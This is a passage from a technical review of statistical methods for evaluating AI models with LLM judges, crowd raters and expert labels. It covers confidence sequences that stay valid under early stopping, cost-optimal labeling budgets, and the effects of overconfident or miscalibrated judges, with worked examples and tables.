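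In one of their experiments, confident mistakes caused problems. Among 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 were fraudulent, and the initial model gave 39 of these a fraud probability below 1%. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the 95% intervals from three methods that targeted uncertain items had coverage between 63% and 82%. Intervals from uniform sampling had 92% coverage, both with and without the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues suspect that the targeted methods often missed the confidently misclassified frauds. A sample without these frauds makes the estimated fraud rate too low and gives little sign of how uncertain that estimate is.

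## Confidence intervals that stay valid when labeling is adaptive or stops early

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the team decides in advance how many labels to buy and computes the interval once. Labels often arrive in batches, and a team may want to check the interval after each batch and stop as soon as the answer looks clear. This can save labels, but it makes the interval miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

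### What repeated checking does

Suppose a model needs a score of 90% to pass, and its true score is exactly 90%. The team checks the interval after each of several equal batches and stops once the interval lies entirely above or below 90%. Each check has a 5% chance of excluding the true score, so the chance that at least one check excludes it grows with the number of checks. In large samples, that chance is as follows.

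| Number of checks | Chance of excluding the true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A team that could keep checking forever would eventually exclude the true score with certainty.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough harms coverage less. Suppose the team uses only human labels, checks the interval after every 50, and stops when the margin is four points or less. For a model with 90% accuracy, the final interval misses the true score about 11% of the time, compared with 7% for a fixed sample of 200. Most of the misses are overestimates, because a lucky run of correct answers raises the average and also shrinks the estimated standard error, which makes the team stop sooner.

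Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, saw the same contrast with real data. Experts checked species labels from camera stations in Kenya, and a Bayesian model gave a 95.5% interval for a biodiversity score after every 25 checks. When labeling stopped because the interval was narrow enough, the final interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 runs. But the interval contained the true score every time it was computed in only 71 runs with targeted sampling and 53 with uniform sampling.

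Some stopping rules don't cause this problem. The method in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) stops when the budget runs out. If the labeling rule is fixed, the values of the human labels don't affect when that happens.

### Betting against a candidate score

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, with at most a 5% chance that any of them excludes the true value. If C_t is the interval after t labels and α is 0.05, the requirement is

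P(θ is outside C_t for some t) ≤ α.

An ordinary interval meets this requirement only for one value of t at a time. With a confidence sequence, the team can stop for any reason or buy more labels than planned. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build these intervals from an imaginary game. For each candidate score m, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that m is wrong. Each new label X multiplies the wealth by

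1 + λ(X − m),

where λ is the size of the bet. A positive λ is a bet that the true score is higher than m. If m is the true score, X − m is zero on average, so the bettor can't expect to gain or lose. If m is wrong, good bets make the wealth grow.

By Ville's inequality, if a bettor starts a fair game with wealth 1 and that wealth can never fall below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why when α = 0.05, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, that outcome alone would push the expected wealth above 1.

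The team can therefore reject any m whose bettor's wealth reaches 20, and the values it has not rejected form the interval. In practice, it makes two bets against each m, one in each direction, and rejects m when the wealth from either bet reaches 2/α, which is 40 when α = 0.05.

The guarantee holds for any bets that keep wealth nonnegative, but poor bets give wide intervals. In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) say that performance depends mainly on the betting strategy. A common strategy is the Kelly criterion, which sets λ to maximize the expected growth of log wealth.

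### Adding the judge and unequal sampling

The game doesn't need raw human labels. It works with any bounded quantity whose average is the true score, given everything the team already knows. Suppose a group of answers makes up a share w of the pool, and the team takes its next answer from that group with probability q. With a human label Y and a judge score f, it can use

Z = judge's average + (w/q) × (Y − f).

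This is the judge's average plus one error, weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in active inference.

In the running example, the judge passes 80% of the answers and flags 20%. Suppose the team draws from each group half the time and tests whether the judge's raw average of 80% could be the true score. It bets that the true score is higher, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer drawn | Human verdict | Z | Wealth is multiplied by |
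|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Correct | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Passed | Incorrect | −0.80 | 0.2 |
| Flagged | Correct | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Flagged | Incorrect | 0.80 | 1.0 |

If the first four labeled answers are a correct passed one, a correct flagged one, an incorrect flagged one and another correct flagged one, wealth starts at 1 and is 1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.44 after each label. After 21 correct flagged answers it reaches 46, and the team can reject 80%. Half of the flagged answers are correct, so this takes about 84 labels on average. A single incorrect passed answer would have cut the wealth by 80%.

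If the true score were 80%, the gains and losses would balance on average. For example, half of the flagged answers and an eighth of the passed ones might be wrong. The chance of gaining 0.2 would then be 1/4 and the chance of losing 0.8 would be 1/16, so the expected change would be zero.

The team must set the chance of selection and the judge's score before it sees the label, as in the sequential version of active inference, and it must also set the bet by then. Suppose the team instead retrains the judge on each new label and then uses the retrained judge's score for the same answer. If the judge has learned the label, Y − f is zero every time, and the estimate stays at the judge's biased average of 80%.

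All three choices can depend on earlier labels. For the betting interval to be valid, each bet only has to be fair given the earlier labels, so the judge and the sampling rule don't have to stabilize, as they do for the ordinary interval for sequential active inference.

### Why no item's chance can be too small

An estimate can be unbiased as long as every answer has some chance of a human label, but a betting interval also requires a known lower limit above zero on that chance. Without this limit, one error could have an arbitrarily large weight, and only a bet of zero would be sure to keep wealth from going negative.

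Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, derive the largest safe bet that the score is above m. If N is the number of questions and h is the smallest chance of selection, it is

1/(m + 1/(N·h)).

For m = 0.9, the limit is 0.53 under uniform sampling. If the least likely question is sampled with a tenth of its uniform probability, the limit drops to 0.09, and wealth grows far more slowly.

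The table shows the effect in the running example, for a pool so large that labeling doesn't change the shares. The true score is 90%, and the bettor makes the best bet that is no more than 80% of the largest safe bet. The label counts are approximate.

| Share of labels on passed answers | Labels to reject a score of 80% | Labels to reject a score of 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (uniform) | 70 | 1,460 |
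| 50% | 80 | 580 |
| 20% | 190 | 1,020 |
| 5% | 740 | 3,760 |

Labeling only flagged answers is the best plan for this judge with an ordinary interval, but with a betting interval it could never reject either score in the table. Sending 5% of the labels to passed answers is still much worse than uniform sampling. Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and passed answers works well because it reduces the variance without restricting the bets too much. The split matters most for scores close to the true one, which take the most labels to reject.

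In an appendix, Zrnic and Candès describe how to apply the betting method to active inference. Mixing their sampling rule with uniform sampling sets the lower limit on each item's labeling probability. With 400 labels, a pool of 10,000 and an even mixture, that limit is 2%. A single term in the estimate could then range from −49 to 50, although all scores lie between 0 and 1. Their election-survey experiment used a related interval that is valid in small samples, but only when the sample size is fixed in advance. Active inference still gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling, and coverage was above the nominal level. The experiment didn't test early stopping.

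### Labels needed in audits and evaluations

Financial auditors face much the same problem as an evaluation team. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, consider a company with many recorded transactions and an AI system that predicts how far each one is misstated. Human auditors check transactions one at a time and stop when the confidence sequence for the misstated share of the money is narrow enough.

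One design samples transactions in proportion to their value times the predicted misstatement. Another samples by value alone and uses the predictions only as a correction, with a weight that works like the λ in PPI++. The method never samples a transaction twice and treats the misstatements already found as known, so the interval narrows toward the exact answer as the audit nears completion.

Lin and colleagues compared these designs with their own method, ATLAS, for estimating what share of a dataset's labels experts would change. An evaluation team might similarly estimate how many of a judge's verdicts humans would overturn. ATLAS groups the items, uses earlier checks to predict the corrections in each group, and uses these predictions for Neyman allocation, mixed with some uniform sampling.

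The table shows the median number of expert checks needed for a margin of two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The last column gives the number for an ordinary interval that uses a fixed, uniform sample and no predictions, assuming the team knows the true variance.

| Dataset | ATLAS, targeted | ATLAS, uniform | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 1,481 |
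| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 119 |

Targeting reduced the number of checks by 26% on the Kenyan records but by only 4% on CleanCoNLL. Sampling in proportion to the predicted chance of an error, as in one of the audit designs, was much worse. On the Kenyan records, it failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks in at least three-quarters of the runs, probably because it gave items that looked correct too small a chance of selection.

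The savings were larger for scores that some corrections affect more than others. Across five such scores, including two measures of classifier accuracy, Lin and colleagues needed 36% to 71% fewer checks with targeted sampling than with uniform sampling. As with the census data in active inference, a team estimating a simple average wouldn't get all of this gain.

Hsu and Shekhar studied language-model evaluation more directly. They used earlier models' results to predict how likely a new model was to answer each benchmark question correctly, then chose which questions to test based on those predictions. When bets are small, the same square-root rule that minimizes variance can also make wealth grow fastest.

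In simulations with 500 questions, targeting often did not help. Even when Hsu and Shekhar gave the method each question's true probability of a correct answer, betting with targeted questions needed many more labels than betting with uniform sampling. They also tried a likelihood-ratio method, which compares the predictions with the closest set of probabilities that average m. It is less sensitive to small selection probabilities but more sensitive to errors in the predictions. No sampling rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was competitive throughout. The results are preliminary and come only from simulated models.

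Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, prove an error bound for sequential active inference that holds at every step up to a planned end. The bound is of little use for stopping early. The estimate starts at zero and adds a small amount for each item, so the bound includes the true score times the share of items not yet processed. Halfway through, that term alone is 45 percentage points for a model whose true score is 90%.

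Their experiments used ordinary intervals at the end of the run. On the election survey from the original active-inference paper, ignoring the uncertainty scores gave slightly narrower intervals than mixing them evenly with uniform sampling. Zrnic and Candès reported a 25% saving on this survey using the batch version, with a mixture tuned on past data. Sfyraki and Wang found similar results for politeness ratings and wine reviews, so the gain from targeting may depend on details that a team can't check beforehand.

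Some newer methods start from e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if a hypothesis is true. Wealth in the betting game is therefore an e-value. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) gives a general way to include model predictions in tests based on e-values while keeping the tests valid at all times. Kilian and colleagues (2026) use prior information about the accuracy of the predictions to narrow the intervals in asymptotic confidence sequences, whose guarantee is only approximate until samples are large.

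### The price, and when early stopping repays it

The cost of continuous checking is easiest to see with a standard asymptotic confidence sequence based on Robbins's work. If σ is the standard deviation per label, the margin after t labels is

(σ/√t) × √((1 + 1/x) × (ln(1 + x) + 2·ln(1/α))).

Here x is t divided by a constant that the team chooses in advance. A constant of 49 makes the sequence most efficient at about 400 labels. At that point the second square root is 3.04 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is 55% wider than the ordinary one. Matching the ordinary interval's precision takes about 2.4 times as many labels.

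For the running example with PPI++ and uniform sampling, the margins in percentage points are:

| Labels | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 800 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The results from Lin and colleagues suggest a similar increase in the number of checks needed. With uniform sampling, ATLAS needed 2.1 times as many checks as the ordinary interval on ReImageNet and 2.5 times as many on CleanCoNLL. It needed fewer than the ordinary interval on the other two datasets, where its predictions removed much of the variance. A fixed-sample interval that used the same predictions would be a fairer comparison, and it might have needed even fewer checks.

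Early stopping helps when the team needs a decision rather than a precise score, such as whether the model is above or below a pass mark. The table, calculated with the same formula, shows roughly when a typical confidence sequence would exclude the pass mark.

| Distance between true score and pass mark | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,200 |
| 3 points | 510 |
| 5 points | 190 |
| 10 points | 60 |

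A fixed sample of 400 would usually be enough for gaps larger than 2.2 points. The confidence sequence stops sooner only if the gap is more than about 3.4 points, so it suits a team that expects many models to be clearly above or below the mark and wants to settle those cases with few labels. A fixed sample is better if most models are close to the mark. The figure of 60 labels is rough because the formula is less accurate for such a small sample.

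Clinical trials use a method that widens intervals less when the number of checks is known in advance. With five equally spaced checks, replacing 1.96 with 2.41 in every interval keeps the overall chance of a miss at 5% in large samples. This makes each interval 23% wider, but the team must keep to its planned checks.

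## Choosing among AI judges, crowd raters and experts for each item, 2025 to 2026

The designs so far treat judge scores as free. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts a human judgment at $5 and a judge call at $0.01 or less. At those prices, judging 10,000 answers costs at most $100, the price of 20 human labels. Stronger judges can cost far more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model, and at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted one. Judging 10,000 answers at $0.36 each would cost $3,600, the price of 720 human labels.

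### The best fixed share of human labels

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, released in June 2025, Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how many answers a team with a fixed budget should judge and what share of them it should send to a human. They use the same estimate as active inference, which took that share as given.

Let V be the variance of the human labels, M the judge's average squared error against them, and c the price of a judge call divided by the price of a human label. The team judges N answers and sends each one to a human with the same probability p. The variance of the estimate is

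(V − M + M/p)/N,

and the expected cost, counted in human labels, is N·(c + p). Judging more answers lowers the variance and raises the cost in the same proportion, so N cancels when the two are multiplied. The best p is therefore the one that minimizes

(c + p)(V − M + M/p) = c(V − M) + M + p(V − M) + cM/p.

Only the last two terms depend on p. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

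p = √(cM/(V − M)).

The expression then equals (√(c(V − M)) + √M)². With human labels alone it would equal V, so dividing the expression by V gives the share of the human-only budget that the team needs for the same precision.

In one version of the running example, 5% of the passed answers are wrong and the judge gives accurate probabilities, 0.95 for passed answers and 0.5 for flagged ones. V is then 0.120 and M is 0.088. With labels at $5 and judge calls at $0.01, the best share of items for humans to label is 7.4%. A budget of $2,000 pays for about 5,280 judge scores and 389 human labels, which give a margin of 3.0 percentage points. If the whole budget goes to human labels, it pays for 400 and the margin is 3.4 points. Using the judge costs 23% less than using human labels alone for the same precision.

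If the team uses the judge's verdicts instead of its probabilities, the best policy changes to sending every answer to a human. The verdicts are wrong on 14% of answers, so M is 0.14, which is larger than V. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by first calibrating the judge's scores on labeled data.

The derivation also assumes that the team can always get more answers to judge. If the best N is larger than the pool, the team should judge the whole pool and spend the rest of the money on human labels.

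### When one rater is enough

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula, every answer should go to a human once M reaches V/(1 + c). But that rule assumes that the team pays for a judge score on every answer, even if it never uses the scores. A team can also buy no judge scores at all. Comparing the minimum above with V shows that the judge is worth paying for only if

M/V < ((1 − c)/(1 + c))².

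For a judge that costs a tenth as much as a human, this limit is 0.67, but the published rule keeps using the judge up to 0.91. At M/V = 0.8, for example, the rule sends 63% of answers to a human and costs 7% more than having humans label every answer.

The table shows the best share of answers to send to an expert who charges $5, followed by the money saved compared with expert labels alone.

| Judge's squared error as a share of V | Judge at $0.01 | Judge at $0.10 | Judge at $0.36 |
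|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5%, saves 87% | 4.7%, saves 80% | 8.9%, saves 67% |
| 0.25 | 2.6%, saves 71% | 8.2%, saves 61% | 15%, saves 46% |
| 0.50 | 4.5%, saves 45% | 14%, saves 35% | 27%, saves 20% |
| 0.75 | 7.7%, saves 21% | 24%, saves 12% | Experts only |
| 0.90 | 13%, saves 7% | 42%, saves 1% | Experts only |

A judge covered by the factor-of-two theorem has a squared error of at least half of V. With uniform sampling, it can therefore save at most 45% of the money at $0.01 a call and 20% at $0.36. In the running example, where M/V is 0.73, the judge stops saving money at about $0.39 a call.

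Using only the judge is never safe unless it matches the human on every answer, because the variance of the estimate approaches infinity as the share of answers that humans label approaches zero. If judge calls are free, the best share falls toward zero only because the number of judged answers grows without limit, and the team still spends its whole budget on human labels.

### Letting the share vary by item

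The team can do better if it knows where the judge tends to err. Let e be the square root of the judge's expected squared error on an answer, and S the average of e over all answers. For any given average share q of human labels, the best chance for each answer is proportional to e, as in active inference. The quantity to minimize becomes

(c + q)(V − M + S²/q),

which has the same form as before. Its minimum is (√(c(V − M)) + S)², and each answer's chance of a human label is

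π = e·√(c/(V − M)).

This is the fixed-rate formula with the answer's own expected squared error in place of the average M. The chance of a human label rises with the square root of the price ratio, so if the judge's price quadruples, the share of human labels doubles.

In the running example, passed answers get a 5.4% chance of a human label and flagged answers 12.4%. The saving rises from 23% to 34%.

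The formula can give an answer a chance above 1 of going to a human when the judge is expensive or very unreliable on some answers. In the example, this happens to the flagged answers once a judge call costs more than about $0.65. In such cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a cutoff for e. Answers above the cutoff always go to a human, and the rest get a chance proportional to e, with a new multiplier that accounts for the answers above the cutoff. Angelopoulos and colleagues find the best cutoff by trying a grid of values.

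### Savings on real data

To use either policy, a team has to estimate V, M and the cutoff. Angelopoulos and colleagues either took these values from a related dataset or calculated them from the expensive rater's scores on the first 200 items.

They tested the first approach on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, using values from comparisons between other models. The cheap rater was Gemma-3 4B, a small model they had trained on those other comparisons. The expensive rating was the majority of ten votes by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so neither rater was human. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the item-dependent policy needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would need. That is a loose target, since 100 or fewer expensive ratings would be enough to reach it.

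They also built an easier test for targeting by keeping only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty. On this test, the item-dependent policy had a clearer advantage over the best fixed share, but it still needed about 50% of the expensive rater's budget at the same target.

The tests with human labels used the first 200 items to estimate the values, and the gains were smaller. On AttributedQA, the item-dependent policy was only slightly better than the best fixed-share policy, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied little between answers. On ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, the two policies did about equally well, and both clearly beat human labels alone. On Seahorse, the judge was weak throughout, so both policies saved little.

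Angelopoulos and colleagues see room for improvement because an ideal version of their policy often did much better than the one they could estimate. But the ideal version used the judge's actual error on each item, so its performance is not a realistic target for yes/no labels. For a team without good uncertainty scores, the more useful finding is that sending the best fixed share of items to the expensive rater beat using that rater alone on every dataset.

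### Spending money on repeated or additional judge calls

An AI judge can give the same answer different scores on different calls. Saha and colleagues divide a fixed number of judge calls among answers to keep the largest error on any single answer small. They treat each score as the answer's true score plus random noise, whose variance σ² differs from answer to answer. Their method gives each new call to the answer with the highest σ² divided by its number of calls so far, so each answer receives calls in proportion to its σ². When σ² is unknown, the method starts with a few calls on every answer and then uses a cautiously high estimate of each variance.

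On HelpSteer2, a collection of model answers with human ratings, this method reportedly needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error. The averaged scores also correlated better with the human ratings.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. It proves that each answer needs only one judge, the one with the lowest price times variance on that answer. Suppose one judge costs $0.01 a call with a variance of 1, and another costs $0.05 with a variance of 0.1. A dollar buys 100 calls to the cheap judge, whose average has a variance of 0.01, or 20 calls to the expensive one, whose average has a variance of 0.005. Spending the whole dollar on the expensive judge is therefore better than spending it on the cheap one or splitting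 it between them.

The best way to divide calls among answers depends on the goal. The total squared error is smallest when the number of calls for each answer is proportional to σ divided by the square root of the price, which is Neyman allocation for labels of unequal cost. Saha and colleagues found that the worst error is smallest when the number of calls is proportional to σ².

Both methods assume that a judge's scores for an answer average out to the answer's true score. If a judge consistently scores half a point too high, the methods estimate the judge's average score instead of the average human label, and even a thousand calls will not remove the error. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unbiased judges are an idealization. In their HelpSteer2 test, which used Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Qwen as judges, the error leveled off above zero as the budget grew, possibly, they suggest,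 because the judges' average scores differed from the reference scores. All three judges had the same price in that test, so only their simulations show how the method handles different prices.

Repeated calls can still help once human labels correct the bias, because they reduce M. Suppose M/V is 0.5 for a single call and random noise contributes 0.2 of that 0.5, so repeated calls can't bring M/V below 0.3. With judge calls at $0.01 and labels at $5, making four calls per answer raises the saving from 45% to 56%. Ten calls give only 53%, because the six extra calls cost more than they save.

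### Combining several judges with human labels

Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, keep human labels in the estimate and choose how many answers to send to each combination of judges. Their method, MultiPPI, uses the labeled answers to estimate how strongly the judges' scores correlate with the human labels and with one another. It then finds the number of calls to each combination and the weights that minimize variance within the budget. As in PPI++, it sets the weights so that the judges' biases cancel.

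They tested MultiPPI with 250 labeled items in each experiment. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best single judge at small budgets, and combining it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at large ones. Pro alone was never the best choice because its scores correlated no better with the human votes than Flash's did. MultiPPI had a lower error than all of these options at every budget.

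Gemini 2.5 Pro judged mathematical solutions from the ProcessBench dataset, reasoning for between 125 and 500 words before each verdict. Shorter reasoning worked better at small budgets, and longer reasoning worked better at larger ones. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but did not generally reduce their bias. The correction with labeled answers removed that bias.

The number of human labels was fixed and the budget covered only judge calls, so these experiments show how to divide money among judges but not between judges and humans. MultiPPI also sets the number of calls for each combination of judges in advance, without looking at the individual answers.

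The method in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) chooses which predictors to use for each item by weighing the price of each combination against the error that would remain. It then sets the item's chance of getting a human label in proportion to the square root of the remaining expected squared error.

They compared it with active inference using a single predictor on three health-care tasks. The table shows how much narrower the 90% intervals were.

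| Task | Predictors | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI summaries of laboratory results | Two language models with different prices | About 10%, at the budget where the two single-predictor methods were equally good |
| Estimating how common hypothyroidism is | Two small classifiers with equal prices | Up to 40% at the lowest budget, about 20% at the highest |
| Checking statements about patients' hospital stays | Two small classifiers with equal prices | About 15% at the lowest budgets, almost none at the highest |

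Only the laboratory task used language models as judges, and its true labels came from errors that Brawand and colleagues had inserted. The budgets also don't count the fully labeled items that the method needs beforehand to learn where each predictor makes mistakes, so a team starting without labels would save less.

Adding another judge helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the existing ones. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that even a judge with a different prompt or model may add almost no information beyond the panel's scores. It suggests calling some judges only for particular kinds of items, such as adversarial ones or those on which the panel disagrees.

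### Crowd raters as a middle tier

Crowd raters usually cost more than a cheap AI judge and less than an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers in the study cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* reports a cost of £0.41 per example for three crowd annotations, including platform fees. At these prices, an expensive AI judge can cost nearly as much as a crowd rater.

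If experts define the true score, crowd labels can be biased just as judge scores can, and a team can correct them in the same way. Cowen-Breen and colleagues describe a chain of corrections in which each rater corrects a cheaper one. With three tiers, the estimate starts with the judge's average, adds a correction from answers the crowd also rated, and then adds a second correction from answers experts rated too. The first correction replaces the judge's bias with the crowd's, and the second removes the crowd's bias.

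The two-rater calculation extends to this case, although Angelopoulos and colleagues do not give the result. Let M_j and M_c be the average squared errors of the judge and the crowd against the experts, with M_c smaller than M_j, and let P_j, P_c and P_e be the three prices. The team judges every answer, sends a random share p₁ to the crowd, and sends some of those on to experts, who label a share p₂ of all answers. If each correction is weighted by the inverse of its share, the variance per judged answer is

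V − M_j + (M_j − M_c)/p₁ + M_c/p₂,

and the cost is P_j + p₁·P_c + p₂·P_e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their product is at least

(√(P_j(V − M_j)) + √(P_c(M_j − M_c)) + √(P_e·M_c))².

The best shares reach this minimum as long as p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1. Suppose the judge's squared error is half of V and the crowd's is a fifth of V, with prices of $0.01, $0.41 and $5.

| Raters | Money needed, compared with experts alone |
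|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 55% |
| Crowd and experts | 49% |
| Judge, crowd and experts | 40% |

The best plan sends about 12% of answers to the crowd and 2.8% to experts. With $2,000, the team would buy about 9,950 judge scores, 1,200 crowd ratings and 280 expert labels.

The savings from crowd raters shrink quickly as the crowd becomes less accurate. At these prices, adding a crowd to the judge and experts helps only if the crowd's squared error is below 72% of the judge's. Crowd votes covered by the factor-of-two theorem have a squared error of at least half of V. Without a judge, a crowd whose squared error is exactly half of V saves only 17% compared with experts alone, because crowd ratings cost much more than judge calls. If a judge with the same squared error is available, adding the crowd saves nothing more.

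Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on such three-tier designs is limited. Cowen-Breen and colleagues found that MultiPPI moved toward a chain of corrections on ProcessBench as the budget grew, but all the tiers below the human labels were versions of the same AI judge. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system closer to a real annotation team, in which language models label most items and people handle the ambiguous ones. On V-SNLI, a dataset of labeled images and sentences, it reached 88.45% accuracy at a lower cost than fully manual labeling. However, the system was designed to label a dataset accurately rather than to estimate a model's average score.

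## When the judge is confident and wrong, 2025 to 2026

Targeted labeling does the most harm when a judge is confident in verdicts that humans would reject. The more confident the judge is about an answer, the less likely that answer is to get a human label, and the more weight the judge's error carries if the answer is sampled.

Suppose that in the running example humans would reject 2% of the 8,000 passed answers, and that half of the flagged answers are correct, so the true score is 88.4%. Because the team trusts the judge, it uses only 20 of its 400 labels on passed answers. Each of those 20 labels stands for 400 answers, so each rejection among them lowers the estimated score by 4 percentage points. A label on a flagged answer stands for only about five answers.

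The variance of the stratified estimate is

0.8² × 0.02 × 0.98/20 + 0.2² × 0.25/380 = 0.00065,

compared with 0.00026 for 400 uniformly sampled human labels. The label-savings factor is about 0.4, so a team that ignored the judge could get the same precision from about 160 labels.

The reported interval usually does not show this. In about two samples in three, all 20 passed answers are correct. The estimate is then 1.6 points too high on average, the team reports a margin of 1.0 point, and the interval contains the true score only about 12% of the time. In the other samples, at least one answer is wrong and the margin is nearly 8 points or more. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true score about 41% of the time. The usual guarantee applies only in large samples, and 20 labels are far too few when one answer in 50 is wrong.

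### How little overconfidence it takes

This can happen even when the judge is only slightly overconfident. Suppose it gives each passed answer a probability of 99.3%, when 98% would be accurate, and each flagged answer 50%. The uncertainty score from the original active-inference method, used alone, then assigns about 20 of the 400 labels to the passed answers. The table gives approximate numbers for other ways to divide the labels.

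| Basis for the division | Labels on passed answers | Labels on flagged answers | Label-savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score alone | 20 | 380 | 0.4 |
| Stratum size | 320 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Neyman allocation, using the judge's probabilities | 160 | 240 | 2.1 |
| Half uncertainty score, half uniform | 170 | 230 | 2.2 |
| Neyman allocation, using the true error rates | 211 | 189 | 2.3 |

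Most of the damage occurs because the uncertainty score leaves out the square root. Neyman allocation includes it and still does well with the same overconfident probabilities. It would send only 20 labels to the passed answers if the judge were 99.996% sure of them.

The half-and-half mixture is safer still because it allocates half of the labeling budget without using the judge's confidence. The passed answers therefore get at least 160 labels, however confident the judge is. A more complex fix is worth using only if it improves on this mixture.

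### What rescaling the confidence can repair

A judge can be overconfident on all the answers and still rank them correctly by difficulty. Temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of each probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T, which the team chooses using labeled data. In the example, a T of about 1.3 turns 99.3% into roughly 98% and leaves 50% unchanged.

If the judge's confidence puts the answers in the wrong order, rescaling can't correct it. Suppose all 160 mistakes are among the 4,000 passed answers that the judge is surest about. For yes/no verdicts, temperature scaling never changes which of two answers has a probability closer to 50%, so those 4,000 answers would still get the fewest labels. A very large T moves every probability close to 50%, making the sampling effectively uniform, which limits the damage but loses the benefit of targeting.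 To do better, the team needs another sign of difficulty, such as the type of question.

A separate problem is that the judge may share the evaluated model's errors and accept a wrong answer with as much confidence as a correct one. In the earlier case, where the judge shares every mistake of a more accurate model, rescaling can lower the estimated probability that a passed answer is correct from, say, 99% to an accurate 89%. That prevents extreme weights but can't identify which passed answers are wrong, so the factor still can't exceed 1.13.

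The right T also depends on how many mistakes the judge and the model share. A T fitted to one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another model, much as Fiedler found for a judge's error rates. Asking several judges reveals a shared mistake only if at least one of them doesn't make it.

### How closely judges' probabilities match human ratings

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared judges' probabilities with individual people's ratings on 14 benchmarks. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the probabilities a judge assigned to the possible ratings as its next word and the shares of people who gave each rating. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap.

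The main judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. The table shows its distance from the human ratings before and after three adjustments. Dirichlet calibration can correct a judge's preference for particular ratings as well as its overconfidence. Human-residual steering, the method the paper proposes, changes the judge's activations at one layer.

| Benchmark | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration | Human-residual steering |
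|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 0.565 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Consistency of summaries (SummEval) | 0.772 | 0.622 | 0.209 | 0.159 |
| Preferences between code answers (HelpSteer3) | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.546 |
| Sentiment (DynaSent) | 0.342 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.302 |

On average, temperature scaling improved the match less than half as much as Dirichlet calibration did, and on DynaSent it made the match slightly worse. Much of the mismatch was therefore not uniform overconfidence, which a single constant can fix. The other three judges, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, started with average distances between 0.49 and 0.56.

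Richer adjustments need human ratings from the task itself. Lyu and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks by fitting Dirichlet calibration to one benchmark and applying it to another. By their measure, this reduced prediction error about 60% as much as fitting it to the benchmark being scored. Adjustments can also make good predictions worse. On HelpSteer2, every trained method worsened at least 71% of predictions in the quarter of items where the unadjusted judge had been most accurate.

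Targeted labeling depends on the judge being least sure about the items it gets wrong, and these distances don't show whether it is. Part of the apparent error comes from disagreement among people. In selected subsets of two collections that test whether one sentence implies another, the original majority label differed from the majority of 100 people on 25% and 32% of items. Even an excellent judge will sometimes confidently disagree with the human label when only one or a few people provide it.

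### A judge that cut the effective sample size by 40%

Lyu and colleagues also used the judge to estimate two averages. On HelpSteer2, they estimated the share of ratings in which the rater found an answer at least mostly helpful, and on the code part of HelpSteer3, the share in which the rater preferred the second of two answers. Each item had a 10% chance of getting human ratings. They simulated the sampling 1,000 times on each of five splits of the data and compared the variance of their estimates with that of estimates from human ratings alone.

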